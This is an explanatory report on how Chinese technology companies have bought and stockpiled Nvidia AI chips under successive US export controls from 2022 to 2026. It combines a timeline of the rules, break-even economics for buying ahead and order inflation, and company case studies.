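# Chinese Stockpiling of AI Chips Under US Export Controls

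## The chips, the export rules and what counts as a stockpile

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI processors. Chinese technology companies, local governments and traders have bought many of these chips before they needed them, partly because they expected the next rule to block the purchase. Some of the chips are in warehouses and others are in underused data centres, which can look like waste or like the ordinary caution of a buyer who may soon lose a supplier. Are the chips as useful in reserve as they would have been to someone else? And what does the stockpiling imply for the controls, which work only to the extent that Chinese developers run short of computing power?

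### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images for games. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that don't depend on one another. A GPU does thousands of these at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors do. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and nearly every chip in this report is one of its products.

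To train a model, a computer runs text or images through it, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to answer users. The same chip can often do both, but they strain different parts of it.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Each holds a share of the model or of the data, and at every step the chips must exchange partial results before any can continue. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Inference is easier to divide, because users' questions are independent and a single chip or a small group can handle each one. Its speed is often limited by memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each word it produces. The best accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth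 memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Workstation and gaming cards use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower.

A chip has at least three speeds that matter: those of its arithmetic, its links to other chips and its memory. The US has restricted different ones at different times, which explains most of the product names that follow.

### Four years of rules and products

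US regulators measure a chip's arithmetic speed with a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold in the first rule. The table gives link and memory speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

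| Date | US action | Limit that mattered | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred the A100 and H100 | Score of 4,800 or more together with links of 600 GB/s or more | A800 (late 2022) and H800 (early 2023), with slower links |
| October 2023 | Barred the A800 and H800 | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 in a dense chip; no link test | H20 (first half of 2024), with far less arithmetic speed |
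| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Memory speed and link speed | RTX 6000D (2025), with slower memory and no fast links |
| July–August 2025 | Promised H20 licences, then asked for 15% of the sales | No new limit | H20 again, under licence |
| December 2025, by rule from January 2026 | Opened H200 sales to case-by-case licences, for a 25% fee | Score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | H200, under licence |
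| September 2026 | No new chip limit | Memory speed; the new card reaches 1,398 GB/s | RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card |

As the last column shows, almost every restriction left buyers a period when the old chip was still on sale or a weaker chip to buy afterwards, and usually both.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Nvidia and its rival AMD had some warning, because they had received notices limiting their exports in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The chip controls took effect on 21 October, according to the law firm Covington (2022). They covered a chip only if it crossed both the arithmetic and the link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia only had to slow the links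 to keep selling to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the resulting A800 and H800 as basically identical to the barred chips, apart from the slower links and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic of the sort that scientific simulations need. For about a year, then, a Chinese company could legally buy something close to the best accelerator in the world, but with slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and rewrote its training software to make up for the lost speed.

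BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the area of silicon in the chip. If BIS had limited only the score, companies could have bought more chips, each a little weaker. Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800 and stop companies from simply combining many smaller chips, Export Compliance Daily reported. A data-centre chip now needed an ordinary licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and had a density of at least 5.92. A band of somewhat weaker chips needed an expedited licence. A data-centre chip with a score under 2,400 and a density under 3.2, for example, needed neither, according to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

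Nvidia built the H20 to fit. Nikkei Asia put its computing power for training at roughly a tenth of the H100's, in an article that appeared as KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. That makes the H20 sound nearly useless, and it was not. The 2023 thresholds did not touch memory speed, and Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei that the chip's configuration really suited inference. A company that had trained its models on H800s could use H20s to serve them. (A separate regulation in 2024 did restrict high-bandwidth memory, but only as a part sold on its own. Memory already packaged with a processor fell outside it.)

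CSET also predicted in that explainer that the new controls would push Chinese companies, at least in the short term, to rely on their stockpiles of previously imported chips and on less advanced chips.

The H20 could be sold without a licence for about a year, until the US government required one in April 2025. By then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about a million of them. The 2023 rule had ignored memory speed and the speed of links between chips. The new limits, as TechRadar described them, ruled out memory as fast as HBM and advanced links between chips. Nvidia responded with the RTX 6000D, a card with GDDR memory and no fast links. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* reports that two procurement sources considered demand tepid and the card expensive for what it did. Buyers may also have seen little reason to stock up on a poor substitute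 because they expected the rules to loosen. In July Nvidia announced that Washington had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August, as Gordon (2025) reported, President Trump offered to allow AI chip sales to China in exchange for a 15% cut.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with a 25% fee for the US government, and the implementing rule followed on 15 January 2026, according to a summary on JD Supra. The H200 is an older chip, but Nvidia did not weaken it for China. BIS limited such licences to chips with a score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and also capped memory speed. Its other conditions include independent testing of the product in the United States and compliance procedures at the Chinese buyer. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300, Nvidia's strongest chip on sale in America, outscores the H20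 by a factor of 23.6 and the H200 by a factor of 3.54. The second figure equals the gap they found between the two countries under the original 2022 rule, so on paper the change reversed three years of tightening. Their measure ignores memory and assumes that the controls hold and that no outside supplier offers a comparable chip.

However, a US licence does not guarantee that H200s will reach Chinese data centres, because Beijing has set its own limits on importing them. Those limits are part of the background to the RTX PRO 5500, the latest product in the table. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the chip appeared on Nvidia's website in September 2026 without a press release, and lists its memory speed as 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia's top accelerators reach about 8,000 GB/s, according to heise online's *Cat and mouse*. Nvidia presumably kept the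 new chip's speed just below 1,400 GB/s on purpose. The chip is meant for professional workstations, and Chinese companies had shown little interest in the related RTX 6000D a year earlier, but they ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites two Reuters sources, who said the companies had hoped for permission to buy something more powerful, but that hope had faded while computing power remained scarce.

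Besides buying chips, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this route in November.

### Ordered, delivered, stored, installed, used

The large numbers in reports about Chinese chip buying often count different things. For example, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at a combined price above $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million. Yet one of the Reuters sources that Stan cites said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards in 2027 for the entire world, and another said Nvidia had told its partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* carried a report of a far lower share. Commercial deliveries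 were due to begin only in the first quarter of 2027, so the $35 billion was the value of orders for chips that the three companies did not yet have.

It may not have reflected real demand either. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to order ten times what it wants. This is order inflation, and it can happen without any chips arriving earlier. It differs from buying ahead, in which a buyer gets chips sooner because a future rule may stop the purchase.

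It can be unclear whether chips count as delivered. Reuters reported in November 2026, in a story AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Someone has taken delivery of the 600,000, but mainland laboratories cannot use them while they are in Hong Kong. Reuters also did not identify their owner. If it is a distributor waiting for a customer, the chips are closer to unsold inventory than to a Chinese company's reserve.

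A stored chip becomes an installed one when somebody puts it in a server and connects the server to power, cooling and a network. An installed chip may still sit idle. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, and the figure depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a data centre's owner has bought 1,000 chips and staff have installed 800 of them. Customers have reserved 600, and on average 300 are running customers' work at any moment. The owner could truthfully report utilisation of 80%, 60% or 30%. Leaving the 200 uninstalled chips out of the total would raise the last two figures to 75% and 37.5%. Comparing utilisation at two data centres is of little use unless it is clear that both figures count the same thing.

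In this report, a stockpile means chips, or parts for making chips, that someone has acquired before they are needed. They may be in a warehouse or installed but idle. Unfilled orders do not count, whatever their dollar value. Chips bought early to beat a deadline count as a stockpile only until they are in full use.

A stockpile is wasteful if its chips are allocated inefficiently, meaning that the same chips could do more useful work in total if some were moved to other users or used at other times. Idleness alone does not make it wasteful. Suppose a video company in Shanghai owns 100 idle chips, while a hospital group in Chengdu runs its own 100 day and night and still has a queue of scans to read. This allocation is inefficient because moving 50 chips from Shanghai to Chengdu would shrink the queue without hurting the video company.

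The case changes if the video company will open a service in March that needs all 100 of its chips, and has good reason to think that nobody will be able to buy any by then. Lending the chips to the hospital until the end of February would still be an improvement, but a permanent transfer might not be, since the benefit of the scans read this winter would have to outweigh the loss of the service in the spring. If such a short loan is impossible, because the chips are hard to move or the hospital's software does not run on them, leaving them idle all winter may be the best practical option. Chips in constant use can also be badly allocated. The hospital's chips are busy around the clock, but the allocation would be inefficient if half of them were repeating scans that no doctor would ever look at.

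## When it pays to buy chips before they are needed

A company that buys a chip a year early ties up its money, risks the chip failing before anyone uses it, and gets an older product than it could have had by waiting. But it will already own the chip if the US or Chinese government blocks the next shipment.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the company will need a certain amount of computing performance in a year, and a chip that supplies it costs $100 today. Buying now costs r, the interest on a loan or the return the money could have earned elsewhere, say 8%. Storage and the chance of failure cost d, say 5%. The largest cost, which is easy to overlook, is g, the yearly fall in the price of equal performance. If $75 next year will buy what $100 buys now, g is 25%, and a company that bought early has overpaid by $25. All three figures are illustrative, although g is based on some data.

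A company that waits to buy chips risks losing its supply. Let q be the probability that supply stops during the year, and m the multiple of today's price that the company would then pay for the same performance. It might buy on the grey market (trade outside the channels authorised by the seller or by US licences), rent chips abroad, or rewrite its software for a Chinese chip. If all of these cost more than the work is worth, the company drops the work, and m is the resulting loss as a multiple of today's price.

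By the time the company needs the chip, buying now has cost it $113. With m at 3, waiting costs $75 if supply stays open and $300 if it doesn't. If the chance of a cut-off is 10%, waiting costs $97.50 on average, so the company should wait. At 20% the average is $120, and it should buy. In general, buying a year ahead is cheaper when

1 + r + d < (1 − q)(1 − g) + qm

which rearranges to

q > (r + d + g) / (m − 1 + g)

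The numerator is what the company loses by buying early if supply never stops, and the denominator is how much more it would pay after a cut-off than in an ordinary year. The threshold is about 17% (0.38 / 2.25) when m is 3 and about 69% (0.38 / 0.55) when m is 1.3. So a company should stockpile a chip that has no good substitute but not one that does, even if it thinks a ban on either is equally likely.

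In the four years after October 2022, the US government twice stopped sales of chips that Chinese companies were buying legally, in October 2023 and in April 2025. That is roughly one year in two, which suggests a q of about 50%, though two events are thin evidence. If q is 50%, buying a year ahead pays whenever a cut-off would raise the company's costs by more than about 51%. An increase that large seems plausible for a developer whose models run only on Nvidia's chips, but doubtful for one that can switch. The length of the cut-off also matters. About three months after the 2025 restriction, Nvidia had a promise of new H20 licences, so a company that could wait that long faced less risk than it first seemed.

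The rule also applies to each additional chip. A company will put its first spare chips to its most valuable work, so m falls as the reserve grows, and the company should stop buying when the next chip no longer meets the threshold. The rule compares averages, but a start-up that would go bankrupt without chips might sensibly buy at a probability below 17%, much as people pay more for home insurance than the average loss.

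Holding a chip for one month costs about a twelfth as much as holding it for a year, so with m at 1.3 the threshold falls from 69% to about 10%. If officials have announced a ban for next month, it pays for even a company with decent substitutes to buy now, as long as the seller can deliver in time.

### How quickly a chip loses its value

The best available estimates of g come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who fitted growth trends to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit arithmetic speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year, so a dollar's worth of performance cost 1 / 1.408 dollars a year later, a fall of about 29%. The same calculation for 32-bit arithmetic gives a fall of about 24%. The 25% in the example is therefore reasonable for a company that mainly needs arithmetic speed.

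Memory speed per dollar, however, rose by only 7.8% a year, which implies a g of about 7%. Memory often limits inference, so a chip kept for inference may lose value far more slowly than one kept for training.

These are trends in launch prices, but market prices can rise. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the hourly rent for an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month because companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips turned to older ones. If the price of equal performance rises, g is negative. With r at 8% and d at 5%, a rise of more than 13% a year makes early buying pay even if nobody expects a ban. Export rules also keep Chinese buyers from getting the newest and cheapest performance, so the price of what they can legally buy probably falls more slowly than the worldwide trend of 29% a year.

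The calculation so far leaves the chip idle. If the company rents it out, or uses it for work of its own, until the need arrives, the earnings offset the holding cost. Call the net earnings y, as a share of the purchase price, and the condition becomes

q > (r + d + g − y) / (m − 1 + g)

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the transaction rate, a chip rented out for half the hours in a year brings in about $12,000. If the chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, and a third of the income goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, y is 20%. These costs are assumptions, and rents inside China may differ, but the effect on the threshold is large.

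| What happens to the chip during the year | Net holding cost | Threshold if m = 3 | Threshold if m = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, g = 25% | 38% | 17% | 69% |
| Idle, g = 29% (16-bit arithmetic) | 42% | 18% | 71% |
| Idle, g = 7% (memory speed) | 20% | 10% | 54% |
| Rented out, g = 25%, y = 20% | 18% | 8% | 33% |

Renting out the chip roughly halves the threshold, so a company with enough power, space and customers has a strong reason to install chips bought early in servers instead of storing them. Rents are an unreliable basis for a long plan, though. In one week of November 2026, the implied rent for a B200 rose by 4.7% while the rent for the newer B300 fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

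### What economists worked out for oil and gas

Economists studied this problem long before AI chips, mostly after the oil embargo of the 1970s. The closest relative of the break-even rule is in Chaton, Creti and Villeneuve (2008), in *Storage and Security of Supply in the Medium Run*, a model of natural gas. Supply is plentiful until a crisis arrives at a random date and never ends. The chance of a crisis is the same every year and does not depend on how much gas people have stored. Many small traders, none of them able to move the price, buy gas and keep it if the expected gain covers interest and storage. If storage itself costs almost nothing, they hold some gas whenever

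crisis price / normal price > (r + λ) / λ

where λ is the yearly chance of a crisis. This is the rule above with d and g set to zero. With interest at 5% and a crisis expected once in twenty years, storage pays if the crisis would more than double the price.

Chips do much worse by the same test. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5%, the illustrative inputs above (8%, 5% and 25%) require m to exceed 8.35. A reserve of idle chips is therefore poor insurance against a rare cut-off, because the owner would have to replace the chips repeatedly before one happened. A reserve makes sense when cut-offs are frequent or one is close.

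Chaton and colleagues also considered a crisis that comes with a warning. If the warning comes early enough, traders store nothing until they hear it, then buy faster and faster as the date approaches. If it comes late, they have to hold some stock before the warning, and the price jumps when it arrives. For chips, this means sudden rules encourage permanent reserves, while long notice encourages a rush to buy before the rules take effect. A crisis known to be short also calls for a smaller reserve.

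A company's estimate of q depends partly on a government's record. The economist Alasdair Smith, writing about trade between the West and the Soviet bloc, argued that the United States may have ended up with the worst of all possible worlds by acquiring a reputation for imposing ineffective embargoes. That reputation gives foreign companies a reason to prepare for the next embargo even if the last one did little harm.

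The break-even rule assumes that a buyer's orders do not affect the price, so the chip costs $100 however many the company buys. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) makes the same assumption about a small country that builds its reserve at the world price. This is reasonable for a medium-sized Chinese software company, but much less so for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, given the size of their H20 orders.

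Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, went to the other extreme. In their basic model a single seller, such as an oil cartel, faces a single buying country for two periods, and production and storage cost nothing. Consumers in each period buy K − ap units, where p is the price, K is what they would use if the good were free, and a measures how strongly a higher price puts them off. In the first period the seller sets a price and the government buys a reserve of S units. In the second the government releases the reserve, so the seller faces demand of only K − ap − S. Its most profitable price is then

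p = (K − S) / 2a

Every unit in the reserve lowers the second-period price. When both sides discount the future at 5% a year, the best reserve is 27.6% of K, and it lowers that price by 27.6%. The seller anticipates this and raises the first-period price by 3.4%. The government sells the reserve for less than it paid, but the country still gains 7.7%, counting both that loss and the benefit to consumers. The seller's revenue rises by 6.0%. No private company would build such a reserve, because almost all the benefit of the lower price goes to other people.

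Nvidia sets its own prices, so Chinese companies with plenty of spare chips could presumably bargain harder. But the main danger to them is that a government forbids the sale, and a stockpile doesn't lower the price of chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell. Nichols and Zeckhauser treat an embargo as an infinite price. They add that where a reserve makes an embargo less likely, everyone in the country benefits, so companies acting separately will hold too little. For chips, that argument holds only if large reserves make Washington less willing to restrict sales, and they might make it more willing.

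In *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, Bahel (2011) modeled an oil importer that could fund research into a substitute to escape the threat of an embargo, and found that the incentive to do so grows as the reserves run down. China's equivalent is developing domestic accelerators. By this logic, a large reserve of Nvidia chips gives China more time to develop them but also makes doing so less urgent.

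All these models leave out two features of chips. First, chips become outdated in storage, whereas oil does not. If the price of a given level of performance falls 25% a year, performance that cost $100 can be bought for about $24 five years later. Second, using a chip doesn't consume it, as burning oil does. Storing oil only postpones its use, but leaving a chip idle for a year loses that year's computing for good. A ban on new chips is also more like a ban on importing cars than a ban on importing petrol, because the existing chips keep running and the shortage grows gradually as they wear out and demand increases. So the best reserve is usually made up of chips already working on tasks their owner could drop in an emergency.

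### Why buyers order more than they want

Fear of shortage also leads buyers to inflate their orders. If the seller delivers only a tenth of each order, a buyer can ask for ten times what it wants, but this works only while the other buyers order what they actually want. If ten companies want 100,000 chips each and the seller has 100,000 to divide in proportion to their orders, each gets 10,000. If one company orders a million instead, it gets about 53,000 and the others get about 5,300 each. The others then order a million too, which brings total orders to 10 million. The seller can deliver only 1% of that, so each company gets 10,000 chips again.

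Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang proved a general version of this result in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). In their model, several identical retailers must place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If total orders exceed output, each retailer receives a share of the output proportional to its order. A retailer loses money on each unit it is short and on each unit it cannot sell. When every retailer rationally chooses its best order given what the others do, they all order at least as much as they would if supply were unlimited, and under mild conditions they order more.

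Retailers limit their orders because output may turn out to be ample, in which case they would have to take everything they asked for. Free returns and easy cancellation remove that risk. The exaggeration can also build up along a supply chain, as retailers inflate their orders to wholesalers, who inflate theirs to the manufacturer. Lee and colleagues conclude that in these conditions orders have "little or even negative informational value" to a manufacturer deciding how much to make. The same applies to anyone estimating Chinese demand from reported orders, such as those for the RTX PRO 5500.

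Remedies exist, but they are not well suited to chips under export controls. A seller can allocate scarce goods according to each customer's past purchases, as General Motors did with its dealers. For chips, this would give buyers another reason to buy ahead, since those who had bought the most would be allocated the most. A seller can also require buyers to commit to their orders. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then take what it has ordered. A Chinese company has good reason to avoid such a commitment when the US or Chinese government may block the delivery.

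Inflated orders can become stockpiles by accident. If the seller finds more supply than expected and the buyer cannot cancel, the company that wanted 100,000 chips may have to pay for several times that number.

### When a sound choice for a company is a poor one for the country

Private stockpiling can be efficient. In the gas model of Chaton and colleagues, traders hold reserves at a level where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Their buying raises the price before the crisis, but it moves gas from a time of plenty to a time of need. This result assumes, among other things, that no single trader is large enough to affect the price and that each pays the full cost of what it holds.

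Private reserves can also be too small. A trader who expects the government to cap prices in a crisis has little reason to store anything, and Chaton and colleagues show that a low enough cap ends storage. A Chinese company might hold fewer spare chips if it expected officials to make it share them cheaply after a cut-off.

With chips, however, the largest buyers can affect the price. Suppose a company buys 100,000 extra chips at $10,000 each, and this raises the price by 2% for other Chinese companies, which buy 500,000. They pay an extra $100 million, which is $1,000 for each chip in the first company's reserve, or 10% of the purchase price. The first company has no reason to count this cost. The money stays in the country if it goes to a Chinese reseller, but if it goes to Nvidia, China as a whole loses it and the national threshold rises from 17% to about 21%.

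If the seller does not raise its price, the harm from stockpiling is a shortage. Klumpp and Su (2024), in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, modelled the hoarding of toilet paper during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who expect a shortage stock up, which makes the shortage worse and gives others more reason to stock up. When prices cannot adjust, the same supply and demand can lead to different amounts of hoarding, depending on what people expect others to do. There is evidence of a similar problem in oil, where prices are free to move. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* notes that observers attributed much of the rapid price rise in two of three supply shocks to companies stockpiling in the hope of profit.

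If ByteDance holds chips that a smaller competitor needed, it may win that competitor's customers. This possible gain makes a reserve more attractive to ByteDance than the computing alone would justify, but China as a whole doesn't benefit when customers move from one Chinese company to another.

Subsidies that expire widen the gap between the company's interest and the country's. Suppose a local government pays 30% of the price of chips bought this year and nothing afterwards. The company pays $70 for the $100 chip, and holding it for a year brings the cost to about $79. Waiting still costs $75, or $300 after a cut-off, so the company should now buy if the chance of a cut-off is above about 2%. The country's threshold is still 17%, because the subsidy is public money and the country bears the whole $113. If the chance is between those two figures, the subsidy gives the company a reason to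 buy this year even though the country would do better to wait. If the government instead promised to pay 30% whenever the company bought, all the company's costs would shrink in the same proportion and its threshold would stay at 17%. Cheap credit has a modest effect, since a loan at 2% instead of 8% lowers the threshold only to about 14%.

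## How large technology companies bought ahead of the rules

The table sets what companies ordered against what they received in the best-known purchases. The delivery figures for the H20 are estimates, explained below.

| Buyer and chip | Ordered | Delivered | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer, A100, from 2021 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Its own AI research | A technical paper by its sister company |
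| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, A800 and other chips, 2023 | $5 billion worth | Probably about 100,000 chips, worth $1 billion | Fear of new rules and a race to build chatbots | Unnamed people |
| Tencent, H800, 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Training its own models | Its president, on an earnings call |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, H20, early 2025 | About 1 million | Fewer than half | Expected US restrictions and growing demand | Unnamed people for the orders, Nvidia's accounts for deliveries |
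| The same three, RTX PRO 5500, October 2026 | More than 3 million | None reported by early December | Running AI models for users | Unnamed people |

### From the A100 to the H800

The earliest of these purchases had little to do with export rules. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade, began building a computing cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021. The cluster had 10,000 A100s, according to a technical paper DeepSeek published in 2024. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that his main motive had been curiosity about AI. High-Flyer used the chips for its own research, so they were not a stockpile in the sense used here. The October 2022 rule then made them harder to replace. When DeepSeek started in 2023, it had access to thousands of A100s that a newcomer could no longer legally buy, although the nearly identical A800 was still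 on sale.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ChatGPT had set off a rush to build chatbots, and the buyers feared that Washington would soon bar the A800 as well.

The US tightened its export controls in October 2023, and the restrictions on Nvidia's chips took effect weeks earlier than scheduled, according to Toh's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that Nvidia had already delivered China's orders for 2023 and had been trying to send some of the 2024 orders early. Most of the $4 billion in chips ordered for 2024 therefore probably never reached the buyers.

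Smaller companies were buying early too. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded the start-up 01.AI, said in an interview that the company had enough chips for the next 18 months, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent stockpiled Nvidia AI chips for a couple of generations* (2023). Toh reports that 01.AI had borrowed from Lee's venture firm to build its reserve because "we felt we had to". The video company Kuaishou had 10,000 A800s, according to a Morningstar analyst who had met its managers.

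Tencent has said more about its reserve than most companies. In November 2023, it told analysts that it had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, partly because it had been the first to order the H800 (Tencent, 2023). Its president, Martin Lau, said these chips were enough to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

Tencent's reserve was probably mostly chips already in use, some of them on jobs that it could drop or move if supplies ran short. A cluster that trains this year's model can also train next year's, so Lau's remark could be true even if every H800 was in constant use. Lau also said that Tencent would try to move inference to weaker chips, to keep most of its best ones for training, and that the ban would limit its ability to resell computing power through its cloud service. Tencent would have had less reason to move inference or limit resale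 if it had thousands of idle H800s.

On the same call, a Tencent executive said the company would spend a further 1% of revenue on equipment in 2024 if it could obtain more GPUs. At that quarter's rate of revenue, 1% was about $850 million a year.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was similarly confident that month, saying the company's reserve would let it keep improving its chatbot for another year or two. But Alibaba cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the uncertainty created by the new chip rules. Executives have reason to reassure investors on these calls, so Alibaba's admission is perhaps more informative than its rivals' assurances, although the rules also gave Alibaba an excuse for abandoning the plan. None of the three companies said how many chips it owned or how many were idle.

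### How many H20s arrived

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, though a common retelling wrongly has them receiving that many. A person briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that the companies wanted the chips as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May, and that deliveries fell short, as KrASIA reported. Another source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion and the chips shipped in time at "several billion".

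The Information reported a larger figure, at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Both reports may be right, because the $16 billion covers Chinese companies in general and the $12 billion covers only the three largest buyers.

Either sum was large compared with Nvidia's sales to China, which were $17 billion in the whole year to January 2025. Those sales had grown by about two thirds from the year before, but their share of Nvidia's revenue fell from nearly 17% to 13.1% because its total revenue more than doubled. The figures are based on customers' billing addresses, so they may miss chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries abroad.

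Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter from late January to late April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. The H20 cost between $10,000 and $12,000, according to Reuters' *Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing's warning* (2025). At that price, Nvidia sold roughly 380,000 to 460,000 chips, including any that went to other customers. The three companies therefore received fewer than half of the million they had asked for, unless Nvidia shipped a great many in the first weeks of January, which belong to the previous quarter.

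Nvidia seems to have kept most of the rest. In April the company warned of a $5.5 billion charge, and it later recorded $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and supplies it had committed to buy. In July it still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, Reuters reported. Together with the chips it had sold that spring, that makes about 1 to 1.2 million, close to the number the three companies had requested. The match may be partly coincidence, since other customers bought H20s too, but it suggests that Nvidia believed the orders and made chips to fill them. If so, the three companies probably did not inflate their orders much.

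Nikkei's source described a million chips as roughly a full year's supply for the companies, or about 83,000 a month. At that rate, they would have needed about 200,000 in the ten weeks or so between the start of Nvidia's quarter and the new restriction. If they received all of the 380,000 to 460,000 that Nvidia sold, they were about 180,000 to 260,000 chips ahead of need, or two to three months' supply. If the full million had arrived by the end of May, they would have been about seven months ahead.

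Even two to three months is probably too high, because other buyers got some of the chips and demand was growing. Some of the apparent stockpiling was an attempt to keep up with users. In February, Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to its messaging app, WeChat, which greatly increased the computing power it needed.

Still, fear of a ban clearly played a part. The three companies had begun preparing for one in 2024, and an executive at a large Chinese technology company told Nikkei that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling H20s. The executive said the chip was still legal and performed well, so "why not?" Buying early made sense, since a ban was perhaps only weeks away.

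A month after the restriction, Lau again said that Tencent had a strong stockpile (Sun, 2025). He now prioritized GPUs for applications that would bring immediate returns, followed by training large language models, whereas in 2023 he had wanted to save the best chips for training. His priorities changed at least partly because new models needed fewer chips. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025), Tencent had trained its models on a smaller cluster with very good results over the previous several months, and it was using stockpiled chips in businesses such as advertising and games. Any H800s held for a future model could therefore bring in revenue in the meantime.

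Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"* reports that the company expected its earlier purchases to last for "a few more generations" of training. A year and a half earlier, Lau had said they would last for a couple of generations. If each new model used up part of the stockpile, it should have been smaller by then. Tencent had added H20s in the meantime, which were well suited to inference and may have freed some of the older chips for training. *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* (Li, 2025) reports that Lau told analysts in August that Tencent had enough chips for training and for upgrading its existing models. That is perhaps a more cautious promise than "a few more generations."

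Other companies wanted more H20s as soon as the US government agreed to license them again. Chinese officials discouraged the purchases and summoned companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to explain them. But four people familiar with procurement told Reuters in September 2025 that demand remained strong because Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon could not make enough chips. This suggests that the companies did not have far more H20s than they could use, although they might also have wanted to refill their reserves while they could.

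Once again, few of the chips arrived, and Nvidia never received the large orders it had hoped for. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales had been only about $50 million that quarter, enough for at most about 5,000 chips.

### Need and exaggeration in the workstation orders

By November 2026 Tencent had stopped saying that it had enough chips. Lau told analysts that the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to every Chinese company, whether it rented or built capacity abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release as a result. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) also reports Lau's view that Chinese chips were fully capable of handling inference. The shortage Tencent described was mainly of training chips. The company had not yet seen any harm to its cloud business,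 according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026).

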